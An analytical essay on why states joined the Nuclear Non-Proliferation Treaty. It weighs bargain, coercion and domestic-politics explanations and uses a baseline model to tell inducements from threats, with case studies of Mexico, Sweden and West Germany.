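# Why States Joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: Inducements, Coercion and Lessons for AI Agreements

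## What the treaty asked and offered, and the rival explanations of why states joined

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is meant to keep the number of nuclear-armed states from growing. Its five nuclear-weapon states promise not to spread their weapons, and every other member promises not to acquire any. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970.

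Nearly every government has joined the treaty. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the membership at 191 states. India, Israel and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's review conference, held every five years, ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had. The last attempts at a compromise failed because of divisions over a paragraph on Iran.

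Such wide membership is odd for a treaty this unequal. Fiji and Lesotho gave up little, since neither was going to build a bomb. West Germany, Japan and Sweden had the industry to build one, and gave up an option that the treaty let five other states keep. A state's compliance cost is what it loses in security or standing by renouncing nuclear weapons. The debate over why states joined is mostly about those with high compliance costs.

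### The articles and the 1967 date

The treaty has eleven articles, which the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes in *Text of the Treaty*. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to receive such weapons, make them, or seek help in making them. The ban also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", because a nuclear charge for digging canals is in practice a bomb. A non-nuclear-weapon state that had joined the treaty could not lawfully have carried out a test like India's in May 1974, which India called a peaceful nuclear explosion.

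Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it has to give up any nuclear weapons it has. South Africa disarmed and joined on these terms in 1991. Changing the date would require an amendment, which any of the five could veto under Article VIII.

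Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections, chiefly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), meant to detect the diversion of this material to weapons. Civilian nuclear technology can produce material for weapons in two ways. The first is enrichment. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same kind of plant can raise that share to a few per cent for most power reactors or to around ninety per cent for a typical uranium bomb. The second is reprocessing, which separates the plutonium made in a running reactor from the spent fuel, so that it can be used in new fuel or in a weapon. Each member's safeguards agreement should enter into force within eighteen months of the start of talks.

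A less noticed paragraph of Article III allows members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the material comes under safeguards. It does not require the buyer to belong to the treaty, so a supplier that refuses fuel until a government ratifies is adding its own condition. This distinction matters when judging whether the treaty's terms or outside pressure led that government to join.

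In return, Article IV confirms the right of all members to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge, but it specifies no reactors, prices or quantities. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. The treaty does not oblige anyone to defend a state that has given up nuclear weapons. Security guarantees, which are commitments by stronger states to defend weaker ones, came from outside the treaty.

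The American and Soviet drafts of the treaty contained no duty to disarm, according to Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*. It was added late, at the insistence of the non-nuclear states, and its force is still disputed. Most states without nuclear weapons hold that the five nuclear-weapon states must actually achieve disarmament, and they can cite a 1996 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. The opposing view treats disarmament as an aspiration, since the treaty sets no method, timetable or means of verification for it. On that view, the non-nuclear states gained rather little from the promise.

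### Signing, ratifying, complying, giving up capability

"Joining" covers several acts that can be years apart. A state signs to announce its intention, and becomes a party when it ratifies by depositing a formal instrument in London, Moscow or Washington. A state that had not signed before March 1970 accedes instead, in one step. Adherence means becoming a party by either route. The dates for ten states, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), show how much time could pass between signature and ratification.

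| State | Signed | Ratified or acceded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 26 July 1968 | 21 January 1969 | 6 months |
| Sweden | 19 August 1968 | 9 January 1970 | 1 year 5 months |
| Taiwan | 1 July 1968 | 27 January 1970 | 1 year 7 months |
| Australia | 27 February 1970 | 23 January 1973 | 2 years 11 months |
| West Germany | 28 November 1969 | 2 May 1975 | 5 years 5 months |
| Italy | 28 January 1969 | 2 May 1975 | 6 years 3 months |
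| Japan | 3 February 1970 | 8 June 1976 | 6 years 4 months |
| South Korea | 1 July 1968 | 23 April 1975 | 6 years 10 months |
| North Korea | did not sign | 12 December 1985 | – |
| Ukraine | did not sign | 5 December 1994 | – |

Whether states complied with Articles II and III is a separate question from why they joined. Scheinman credits American pressure in the 1970s and 1980s with shutting down undeclared nuclear programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Both had ratified the treaty by the mid-1970s, so whatever led them to ratify had evidently not settled whether they would pursue the bomb.

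A state can comply with the treaty and still keep the capacity to build a bomb. The treaty forbids weapons but allows enrichment and reprocessing under safeguards. Japan, a member in good standing, has plants for both. It has what specialists call latent capability, meaning the materials, plants and skills to build a bomb fairly quickly. So an explanation of why Japan ratified the treaty in 1976 does not necessarily explain why it has no bomb.

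### What each explanation predicts

The usual account, which dominates official speeches, is the grand bargain, in which states gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for peaceful technology, a promise of disarmament, or both. The main rival holds that stronger states pressed reluctant ones to join through alliances, fuel supplies or credit. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020) surveys this literature, much of which combines the two explanations. Daniel Verdier, for instance, thinks the bargain was enough for some states, while others needed extra inducements or specific threats from the two superpowers. A third group of explanations emphasizes norms and domestic politics. In these accounts, a government joins because it has come to see the bomb as improper for a country like its own, or because opponents of the bomb have won office.

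These accounts imply different patterns in when states ratified. Articles IV and VI offered every state the same terms from the start, so the bargain alone cannot explain why Mexico took six months to ratify and Japan more than six years. Defenders of that explanation have to show that the terms improved or became clearer for the late ratifiers, perhaps once they knew what the inspections would involve. If coercion was the main cause, ratifications should cluster after a supplier or protector hardens its policy. On the domestic account, they should follow elections and cabinet changes while the external terms stay the same.

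O'Mahoney finds that ratifications bunched together after India's test, when the United States and Canada began to push for them. South Korea, Italy and Japan all ratified within about two years. This sequence fits coercion well, but the dates alone cannot rule out a selection effect. If officials aim their pressure at states that are about to ratify anyway, ratification will follow pressure even where the pressure did little. O'Mahoney's own documents show that in August 1974 Fred Iklé, head of the American arms control agency, proposed concentrating on Japan and Italy because they were already "close to a decision".

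Private records can show what leaders thought they were trading. If states joined as part of a bargain, their papers should describe reactors and disarmament as what they wanted in return for ratifying. If they were coerced, officials should have written about their worries over fuel, loans or troops. If the third family of explanations is right, the papers should discuss reputation and party advantage. The American records contain evidence both for and against coercion. In January 1969 Richard Nixon told his National Security Council that there was to be "no arm twisting" over the treaty, and a directive the following month forbade American officials to press other governments to sign or ratify. That order counts against the claim that Washington coerced its allies into the treaty from the start. But by late 1974, on O'Mahoney's reading of the archives, American officials were trying to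 make Italy and Japan believe that their fuel supply depended on ratifying.

As evidence against the bargain, O'Mahoney cites Dane Swango, who went through the diplomatic documents and found no shared understanding during the negotiations that states would receive nuclear assistance in exchange for renouncing the bomb. This counts against the bargain as an account of how the treaty came about. It is weaker evidence about ratification, since a cabinet in 1975 could have seen a trade that no negotiator had spelled out in 1967. Private papers also have their own bias, because a minister who wants to ratify has good reason to tell sceptical colleagues that foreign governments have left them no choice.

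The hardest evidence to find, and probably the most useful, is what happened when someone withdrew a benefit or a threat. If states joined partly in return for disarmament, members should leave or cheat when the five nuclear-weapon states fail to disarm. Scheinman finds no direct evidence that progress or setbacks in arms control change whether states pursue the bomb. Iran and North Korea sped up their secret programmes in the 1990s and 2000s, while the American and Russian stockpiles were shrinking. He does find non-nuclear states refusing to support tighter inspection rules until the five do more to disarm. Article VI therefore seems to affect members' willingness to take on new duties more than whether they keep their original duty not to acquire nuclear weapons.

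This is limited evidence about why states joined, because a state may stay for reasons it did not have when it entered. Leaving is also conspicuous, since Article X requires three months' notice to all parties and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" that threaten the country's supreme interests. Iran's parliament was debating leaving in November 2026, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) connects the debate with the American aim of stopping any Iranian nuclear programme, a security motive rather than disappointment over disarmament.

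The evidence on the technology half of the bargain conflicts. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that members were on average no more likely than non-members to receive peaceful nuclear technology, and perhaps less likely to sign a cooperation agreement with a supplier. O'Mahoney responds that suppliers did tie assistance to membership in the three ratifications he studied. Both could be right, because when a threat to cut off fuel works, the state ratifies and keeps receiving fuel, so a count of who received what shows no change.

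### Offers, threats and the baseline

Distinguishing inducement from coercion requires a baseline, which is what the state could have expected if nobody had made the proposal. An inducement is a benefit beyond that baseline, offered on condition that the state joins. Coercion is a threat to leave the state worse off than the baseline unless it joins or complies.

The fact that a government ratified doesn't show whether it was responding to an offer or a threat. Let *b* be the value of what a government expects without any proposal, *J* what it gets from outsiders if it joins, *N* what it gets if it refuses, and *c* the compliance cost. The government joins when *J* − *N* is greater than *c*. Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 3. A supplier offering something new might raise *J* to 14 and leave *N* at 10, while a supplier threatening to take something away might leave *J* at 10 and cut *N* to 6.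 The gap is 4 in both cases, so the government ratifies. Because the decision depends only on the gap and the compliance cost, nobody can infer *b* from ratification alone.

The difference reappears in how each state fares. After complying, the first government has 11, one more than if the supplier had not intervened. The second has 7, which leaves it worse off than if the supplier had not intervened. Both have a reason to reconsider if the gap later closes.

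Philosophers have argued about where to set the baseline since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion, which set the pattern for most later work, according to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. Nozick compared a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. Harry Frankfurt objected that this baseline is often unstable. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a worse offer.

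A supplier's offer to build a reactor on condition that a state joins the treaty is clearly an inducement if the state has no reactor and no promise of one, because refusing leaves it no worse off than before. This is doubtful only if the state had good reason to expect the sale without the treaty.

Continued fuel for an existing reactor is harder to classify. The government has already paid for the plant, which is useless without fuel, and its planners assumed that deliveries would continue. Measured against that assumption, "ratify or the shipments stop" is a threat. But if the contract is about to expire and the supplier makes ratification a condition of the next one, the supplier looks like Frankfurt's merchant, asking a higher price for something it never owed. If the comparison is with having no fuel from that supplier at all, any delivery counts as a benefit. Expectations also change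 over time. After India's test, Canada ruled out nuclear deals with states that had not ratified. A customer already relying on Canadian supply had planned on the older terms, and O'Mahoney calls the new ones coercive. A country seeking its first reactor ten years later would have known the rule from the start and could fairly have regarded it as part of the offer.

An old defence guarantee has the same ambiguity and usually no contract to settle it. If an ally has counted on protection for twenty years, a hint that it will end unless the ally ratifies is a grave threat. The protector can reply that it spends money and takes risks every year to protect the ally, that it had been thinking of leaving anyway, and that staying is a new favour. Sometimes this will be true. But the protector can also create the expectation that it will leave, by talking publicly about troop withdrawals before offering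 to keep the troops there. If the baseline is what the ally expected on the day of the offer, the offer will be recorded as an inducement. It is safer to use what the ally expected before the hints began.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. Whether Canada wronged its customers depends on what it owed them. The relevant baseline for explaining why a government ratified is what its own officials expected before anyone mentioned the treaty. Researchers can look for those expectations in fuel contracts, reactor plans and defence estimates from the years before the demand.

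## Mexico and Sweden: joining on the treaty's own terms

Mexico and Sweden both helped write the treaty, and nobody seems to have threatened either of them over it, so they are good candidates for states that joined because of what the treaty itself offered. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) puts both among the states that needed no side deals or specific threats. Sweden is much the more interesting case because, unlike Mexico, it could have built a bomb in the 1960s.

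### Mexico's four amendments

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, where most of the negotiating took place. The drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, which creates no obligations. On 19 September Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, proposed four changes. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) collects declassified American records that show what happened to each.

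| Subject | Mexico's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV) | States able to help have a "duty to contribute" | They "co-operate in contributing" |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions (Article V) | Nuclear-weapon states must provide the means, through international bodies | Parties take "appropriate measures" to make the benefits available |
| Disarmament (Article VI) | Nuclear-weapon states negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on listed measures | All parties negotiate in good faith on "effective measures", with no list |
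| Regional nuclear-free zones (Article VII) | States may agree on such zones | Accepted |

The word "duty" mattered most for the technology half of the bargain. Mexico's text would have obliged every party "in a position to do so" to help develop nuclear industry, especially in states without nuclear weapons. A government that asked for a reactor and was refused could have called that a breach. Adrian Fisher and Alexei Roshchin, the American and Soviet negotiators, agreed within two weeks that "duty" was unacceptable. Over lunch in October, Castañeda proposed "shall contribute" instead and agreed to Fisher's request to add "cooperate". The lecture notes *International Nuclear Controls* (2021) credit an overwhelming majority of UN members with rejecting the duty, but according to Burr's documents, the two superpowers had removed it months before the General Assembly took up the treaty.

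The disarmament article lost its precision for several reasons. The American delegation disliked "all speed" because critics at a later review conference might use it to accuse the nuclear powers of failing to meet their obligations. Washington also wanted the article to mention verification. The Soviet side objected that this would make the non-nuclear states suspicious, when the article was meant to please them, and the two settled on "effective measures". Castañeda (1969), in *La no proliferación de las armas nucleares en el orden universal*, reports the Soviet delegate's explanation for the missing list: if it included an end to nuclear tests, the Americans would want another measure to compensate, the Soviets would then want a third, and so on. Britain suggested a general formula instead. Roshchin saw no harm in such an article, since the two powers would be negotiating in Geneva for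 years anyway.

Castañeda thought he had won on substance. He saw no sense in obliging the nuclear powers to reach an agreement with each other, but they could oblige themselves to try. He admitted that this was an imperfect obligation with no penalty. He counted on the review conference due after five years. If it found no progress, he wrote, the non-nuclear states could withdraw from the treaty and recover their freedom.

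Mexico ratified the NPT in January 1969, six months after signing. It gave up very little, because it had no nuclear power programme and had already renounced the bomb on stricter terms under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 Latin American agreement it had helped to create. That treaty also bans the stationing of other countries' nuclear weapons, which the NPT allows. Castañeda lists Mexico among some twenty countries that would have the plutonium and the resources for a bomb by about 1980. But he also cites a 1967 American study that named seven countries able to build one within two years, and the seven included Sweden but not Mexico. Even without the NPT, Mexico would almost certainly have had no bomb.

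Castañeda told the Geneva committee in June 1967 that the duties of non-nuclear states were justified in themselves, not only as a return for what the nuclear powers would give. He argued this from the fact that non-nuclear states had started the campaign for a treaty. A year later his colleague Alfonso García Robles was canvassing Latin American governments for support for the draft. *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (García Robles, 1968) records that Argentina and Brazil would not support it while it banned peaceful nuclear explosions. Mexico bargained hard over the terms of a treaty that it wanted anyway. It had to give up almost nothing to comply, so almost any benefit would have been enough, and its quick ratification is very little evidence of how much the offer was worth.

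### Swango's objection and the best reply

Swango's finding about the negotiators, from his 2014 archival study, is a problem for the technology half of the bargain because both parties to a trade must know what they are exchanging. The loss of the word "duty" fits his argument. So do the wishes of the industrial states, which mostly wanted the treaty not to interfere with them. Italy and West Germany opposed restrictions on their nuclear industries, and Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, asked that the treaty not hinder research. These governments already expected to develop nuclear power. For them, Article IV was largely a promise that joining would not leave them worse off, which is less than an inducement.

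The best reply is that the negotiators were bargaining, though not over reactors. One of the five principles the UN General Assembly set for the treaty in 1965 required an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker 1980), written by a former member of Egypt's delegation at Geneva, analyses Article IV under that principle, and Castañeda appealed to it when he presented his amendments. American officials were thinking similarly. In April 1967 Henry Owen, the State Department's head of policy planning, suggested assurances about peaceful technology in a memorandum on how to get non-nuclear countries to join. That October William Foster, director of the arms control agency, described the Mexican amendments as the "fall-back for which we have been preparing", which suggests that the Americans meant to get something in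 return for accepting them.

The superpowers wanted votes in the General Assembly and, later, signatures. In return they offered changes to the treaty's wording, and they offered the same wording to every country. This was a bargain of sorts, but a much more limited one than official speeches describe, and it doesn't contradict Swango's finding about assistance. Burr thinks that archives outside the United States might show whether the new wording changed any government's mind. Washington did later use assistance as an incentive. At the time of GAO's *Evaluation Of U.S. Efforts To Promote Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, more than fifty countries were still outside the treaty, and the United States was offering technical help to bring more of them in.

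In 1961 Sweden got the United Nations to ask states on what conditions they might renounce nuclear weapons, and sixty-two governments replied. According to *International Nuclear Controls*, most wanted particular neighbours, or every state in their region, to renounce the bomb as well. Several, including Italy, also wanted the superpowers to halt their build-up. The treaty deals with the most common condition in Articles II and III, which bind the neighbours and subject them to inspection, rather than in Article IV or Article VI.

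### Sweden's option and Erlander's condition

Sweden's own position in those years was close to the majority's. Its defence research institute had begun studying nuclear weapons soon after Hiroshima, and in 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for a Swedish bomb. The governing Social Democrats split over it. From 1958 the government refused to fund the design of a weapon but paid for research into protection against nuclear attack, which taught the scientists much of what they would need to design one. This policy, which officials called "freedom of action", let the party postpone the decision for about ten years.

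In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, explained the policy to the Americans. He said that Sweden could develop its own nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily" and did not want to, but that this would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. He hoped that a great-power agreement to end nuclear tests and limit the number of nuclear states would "spare the Government from facing this issue" (Verdier, citing Paul Cole).

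Verdier reads this as a clear link between Sweden's renunciation and the NPT, but the link, though real, is somewhat loose. No draft of the treaty existed in 1963, and Erlander wanted a great-power agreement to end tests and keep West Germany and other states from getting the bomb, not to provide reactors or a promise of superpower disarmament. A non-nuclear West Germany was not strictly an inducement either, since Sweden would have benefited from it whether or not Sweden joined the treaty. At most, a refusal by a capable neutral like Sweden would have made it harder for other governments to press West Germany to join.

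Erlander also had a reason to exaggerate. Washington was then promoting a NATO nuclear force with West German participation, and a warning that Sweden might follow West Germany was a good argument against that plan, whatever he privately intended.

Sweden ratified six weeks after West Germany signed on 28 November 1969, which suggests a possible link between the two decisions. But Sweden had signed fifteen months before West Germany. American-Soviet talks on limiting strategic arms had also opened in November 1969, so the timing fits a disarmament motive equally well.

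Several other explanations compete with the treaty, but explaining why Sweden did not build a bomb is different from explaining why it gave up the right to build one. Cost explains the first. A bomb would have taken money from aircraft and conventional forces, and by the 1960s parts of the armed forces had lost their enthusiasm for it. In a 1967 report quoted by Castañeda, UN experts warned that a new nuclear state would enter a second arms race without being able to leave the first. But keeping the option open was cheap by comparison, so cost is a poor explanation for why Sweden signed it away.

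Party politics explains this better. The Social Democrats' women's federation had come out against the bomb in 1956, while others in the party, at first including Erlander, leaned towards it. An international treaty allowed the leadership to settle the question without declaring either wing the winner, and Erlander's hope of being spared the issue seems to reflect his concerns as party leader. Maria Rost Rublee, who explains nuclear restraint through international norms, also counts Sweden among her cases. In 1968, the year Sweden signed, parliament accepted that nuclear weapons were not in the country's security interest.

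American technology weakened Sweden's weapons option more gradually. The military planners had hoped to get plutonium from Swedish heavy-water reactors running on Swedish uranium. During the 1960s the electricity companies turned to light-water reactors, which needed enriched uranium that the United States could supply cheaply and only for peaceful use. Each step left less plutonium that Sweden could lawfully have used in a weapon. This shift made the treaty easier to accept by 1970 than it would have been in 1960, and it happened without any threat to stop deliveries.

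The case for informal American protection rests partly on a comparison with Norway. Verdier notes that Norway ruled out the bomb once it was in NATO, whereas neutral Sweden kept a weapons programme until 1972. Yet a 1960 National Security Council paper recommended that the United States be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, and Swedish officers had quiet contacts with NATO countries. Erlander's ministers may well have counted on such help. But that help was against the Soviet Union, and in 1963 Erlander still treated a West German bomb as a reason to reconsider.

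Without the treaty, Sweden would probably have stayed non-nuclear for as long as West Germany did. By 1968 the military case for a bomb had weakened, the civilian reactors were unsuited to a weapons programme, and the governing party did not want a political fight over the issue. The treaty turned Sweden's long postponement into a legal commitment under inspection, which was a real effect but a smaller one than stopping a bomb. If West Germany had acquired nuclear weapons, Sweden's restraint would have been much less certain, and there would probably have been no NPT for it to join.

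### The disarmament promise as a motive

Sweden campaigned as persistently as any country for the treaty to include disarmament obligations. In 1965 it joined India in proposing to combine a non-proliferation agreement with first steps to cap the superpowers' arms race. In October 1967 its delegate, Alva Myrdal, argued that smaller nations could give up nuclear weapons only if the superpowers disarmed.

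Four months later she asked for far less. She complained that the new draft had weakened Mexico's text, and proposed adding "at an early date", putting "nuclear" before "disarmament" and mentioning a full test ban somewhere in the treaty. Accepting the word "nuclear" was a real concession for the Americans. Their negotiators had resisted it the previous October because they would not endorse abolishing nuclear weapons while Soviet conventional forces outmatched NATO's. In February the State Department accepted Myrdal's changes almost gratefully, and Moscow agreed in March. According to Burr's documents, the department's main objective was to win the non-aligned states' support for the treaty.

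So the demand for disarmament changed the treaty's text, but no clear case has come to light in which the promise of disarmament decided a ratification. Sweden is the best candidate, yet it ratified when the strategic arms talks had only just opened and had produced nothing. If disarmament had been its real condition, it could have waited for a result, as several participants at a meeting of the anti-nuclear Pugwash movement had suggested in April 1968. The promise may have made ratification easier to defend at home, especially for a party that had postponed the bomb in the name of disarmament. But it was hard to use as a condition, because the United Nations resolution on the treaty, from June 1968, called for effective steps towards nuclear disarmament to follow the agreement, so the non-nuclear states had to commit themselves first.

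Other governments' reactions support this. A West German diplomat, Berndt von Staden, told the Americans in October 1967 that Bonn would welcome a disarmament article, but getting West Germany's signature took far more than that. According to Castañeda, India and Brazil insisted that the nuclear powers' duty to begin disarming take effect at the same time as the treaty. He thought this would mean no treaty, since a quarter of a century of disarmament talks had led nowhere. India has never joined, and Brazil stayed out until 1998. When a Canadian envoy defended the finished text to Indira Gandhi in April 1968, she replied that it merely consolidated the status quo between nuclear haves and have-nots.

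## West Germany: from opposition to ratification, 1954–1975

West Germany had a strong reason to want a bomb, because the Soviet forces facing it outmatched anything NATO could field. It also depended on the United States, which kept six divisions there. If pressure from a protector could make any government join the treaty, it should have worked on West Germany. Yet the West German government resisted the draft treaty for years and ratified only in 1975.

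West Germany had already accepted a narrower limit in 1954. In return for entering NATO and recovering most of its sovereignty, it declared that it would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its own soil. This left it free to help make them elsewhere, as Lanoszka notes in *Atomic Assurance* (2018), a study of how American alliances affected the spread of nuclear weapons. Konrad Adenauer, chancellor until 1963, told President Kennedy that the promise held only while circumstances stayed the same, and that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had agreed with this reading. American officials looked into the claim in 1962 and could not confirm it.

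### The troop scare and the project with France and Italy

In the mid-1950s President Eisenhower wanted to save money by relying more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers. West Germans had two reasons to dislike this. A 1955 NATO exercise, Carte Blanche, had simulated a nuclear war over the alliance's own territory, with more than five million West German casualties. The policy also suggested that American troops might leave, and their presence was Bonn's best assurance that the United States would fight if the Soviet Union attacked.

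On 13 July 1956 the *New York Times* reported, on thin evidence, that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the American army by a third. Adenauer wrote to Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. In the autumn he predicted that American troops would leave Germany within three or four years. In October he moved Franz Josef Strauss from minister for atomic affairs to minister of defence. The following February he spoke publicly about making nuclear weapons with France on French territory, which the 1954 declaration did not forbid. In December 1957 West Germany, France and Italy quietly began a joint project.

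The three governments' collaboration lasted about six months. Charles de Gaulle cancelled it in June 1958, soon after he returned to power in France, and Lanoszka finds no later West German attempt to start a weapons programme. So France, not the United States, ended West Germany's closest approach to a bomb. American officials knew that the three governments were working together but were unsure how far the work involved nuclear weapons.

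Lanoszka thinks the troop scare was the main cause. The obvious alternative is that Adenauer simply feared the Soviet Union, but Lanoszka makes a good case against it by pointing out that relations between Bonn and Moscow had been improving since 1955. Adenauer's concern with status is harder to rule out. Britain already had the bomb, France was working on one, and he did not want West Germany to be a second-class member of NATO.

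### The planned NATO force

American officials still worried after 1958 that West Germany might build a bomb, so they tried to give it a share in allied nuclear weapons instead. In December 1960 the Eisenhower administration proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet armed with nuclear missiles that NATO members would own jointly. Sailors from several countries would crew it, and missiles could be fired only if every participating government agreed. In 1963 Kennedy began pressing the allies to accept the plan. He told the British prime minister that if it failed, the Germans were "bound to move in much more dangerous directions". West German ministers encouraged this fear, saying that the force would help prevent "nationalistic adventures" at home.

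Few other governments wanted the fleet. Britain meant to keep its own deterrent, and de Gaulle disliked anything that tied Europe more closely to the United States. Poland and East Germany saw the fleet as a way for Bonn to acquire nuclear weapons, and Moscow came to reject any non-proliferation treaty that allowed it. Between late 1964 and early 1965 the Johnson administration quietly dropped the idea because it needed Soviet help with a treaty, especially after China's first nuclear test in October 1964.

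West Germany got a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group instead. The group's members could see nuclear information and discuss strategy, but the group made no decisions about using the weapons. This was a defeat for the West German government, which had hoped for a share in the weapons.

### The uproar of 1967 and Bonn's conditions

By the time the United States showed its allies the draft treaty in early 1967, West Germany had a "grand coalition" of its largest parties. The chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, was a Christian Democrat, and his foreign minister, Willy Brandt, led the Social Democrats. Strauss, now finance minister, led the Christian Democrats' Bavarian sister party. He called the treaty a "Versailles of cosmic proportions", likening it to the peace terms the victors imposed on Germany in 1919. Between them, he, Adenauer and Kiesinger also compared it to the Yalta conference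 and to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American scheme to strip Germany of heavy industry. Strauss threatened to resign and bring down the government if it agreed to the treaty.

The government also had more specific worries, and it negotiated over them for most of the next three years.

| Subject | Bonn's worry | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| NATO consultation and nuclear sharing | The treaty might end German participation in NATO's nuclear planning and operations | American statements that existing arrangements remained lawful |
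| A future European force | The treaty might bar a united Europe from having nuclear weapons | An American statement that a federal Europe could have them if Britain or France belonged to it |
| Civilian industry | Inspectors, some of them Soviet, might steal industrial secrets | Inspection by the European community's own nuclear agency, under the IAEA's rules |
| Soviet intervention rights | Moscow claimed a right under the UN Charter to intervene in Germany | Talks with Moscow on renouncing force |
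| Duration | The treaty might bind West Germany for ever | An initial term of 25 years |

The Soviet claim rested on Articles 53 and 107 of the UN Charter, which exempt certain measures against the enemy states of the Second World War from the Charter's ordinary rules. After Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the claim seemed to be more than a legal technicality.

Nuclear sharing mattered most to the military. The United States kept warheads in West Germany under its own control, and West German aircraft were to deliver some of them in a war. The first Soviet draft of the treaty, in September 1965, would have banned this arrangement. In private talks the following autumn, the two superpowers agreed on wording that did not mention it. The United States then told its allies that the treaty allowed whatever it did not forbid.

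*The Persistent Legacy* (Lutsch 2015), a history of Germany's place in the nuclear order, explains why this did not satisfy Bonn. Bonn had only an American legal opinion, which the Soviet Union had neither confirmed nor disputed in public. West German diplomats asked the Americans to repeat it at every opportunity, and American officials grew visibly tired of the subject. In September 1968 President Johnson went somewhat further in a letter to Kiesinger, agreeing not to order German forces to make selective use of nuclear weapons if the chancellor objected.

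Johnson's concession offered something new, but most of the other assurances promised only that the treaty would not take away what West Germany already had or hoped to have. Those assurances fell short of inducements, but they reduced what West Germany would give up by complying.

### The signature and the wait for ratification

The grand coalition remained deadlocked over the treaty until the election of September 1969. Brandt then formed a government with the Free Democratic Party, leaving Strauss and the Christian Democrats in opposition, and signed the treaty on 28 November. According to Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*, the conditions set out in an accompanying note included undisturbed collective security in NATO, a continuing American nuclear guarantee and no obstacle to European union.

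Ratification took another five and a half years, mainly because Bonn wanted to settle the inspection question first. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, already had its own inspectors, and West German officials trusted them more than IAEA teams that might include Soviet citizens. In April 1973 Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons signed an agreement with the IAEA. Euratom would keep accounting for nuclear material and inspecting plants, while the IAEA would verify Euratom's findings, partly by attending its inspections. This let West Germany meet the treaty's requirements without giving up a system it already knew.

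West Germany ratified on 2 May 1975, the same day as Italy, another Euratom member. This was less than a year after India's test, when American and Canadian officials were pressing other governments to ratify. But the inspection agreement had removed Bonn's largest practical objection thirteen months before the test, and therefore before that pressure began. The agreement also does not explain why ratification took another two years. Lanoszka notes that some scholars credit Christian Democrats' gradual acceptance of their country's status.

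### Gerzhoy's theory

*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015), which covers 1954 to 1969, makes the best-known case that the United States coerced West Germany. In its theory, an ally with a dangerous neighbour cannot be certain that its protector's promise, however firm today, will still hold in ten years. The ally therefore wants both protection and a bomb of its own, and further promises alone will not change that. The protector has to threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally keeps pursuing the bomb.

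But a threat to leave gives the ally a reason to stop only if stopping will keep the protector there. So the protector must also promise that its protection will continue, or even grow, if the ally complies. Whether this works then depends on how heavily the ally relies on the protector's forces.

A simple calculation shows why the promise matters. Let *S* be the value of protection to the ally, *p* the chance that it will be protected if it gives up the bomb, *q* the chance if it refuses, and *c* what it loses by complying. The ally complies when (*p* − *q*)*S* is greater than *c*. Suppose *S* is 10 and *c* is 3. Without a threat, *p* and *q* might both be 0.9, so the ally loses no protection by refusing. A believable threat that cuts *q* to 0.4 raises (*p* − *q*)*S* to 5, and the ally complies. But if the same threat convinces the ally that its protector wants to leave anyway, *p* may fall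 to 0.6. Then (*p* − *q*)*S* is only 2, and the ally refuses. *c* probably rises too, since a bomb is worth more to a country that trusts its protector less.

In *The only choice is both choices*, Korda (2018) draws on the history of several alliances and similarly advises protectors not to rely on assurance or coercion alone.

Gerzhoy counts 12 of 27 American clients as having explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, a largely admiring review of Gerzhoy's article, finds this persuasive because several of the twelve, including West Germany and South Korea, hosted large American forces and so should have been the easiest to reassure. The count shows that protection often failed to remove interest in the bomb. It is weaker evidence about whether protection reduced that interest, because the United States tended to station troops in the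 countries with the most dangerous neighbours. Without protection, more of the 27 might have sought nuclear weapons. "Explored" also covers much activity that stopped well short of a weapons programme.

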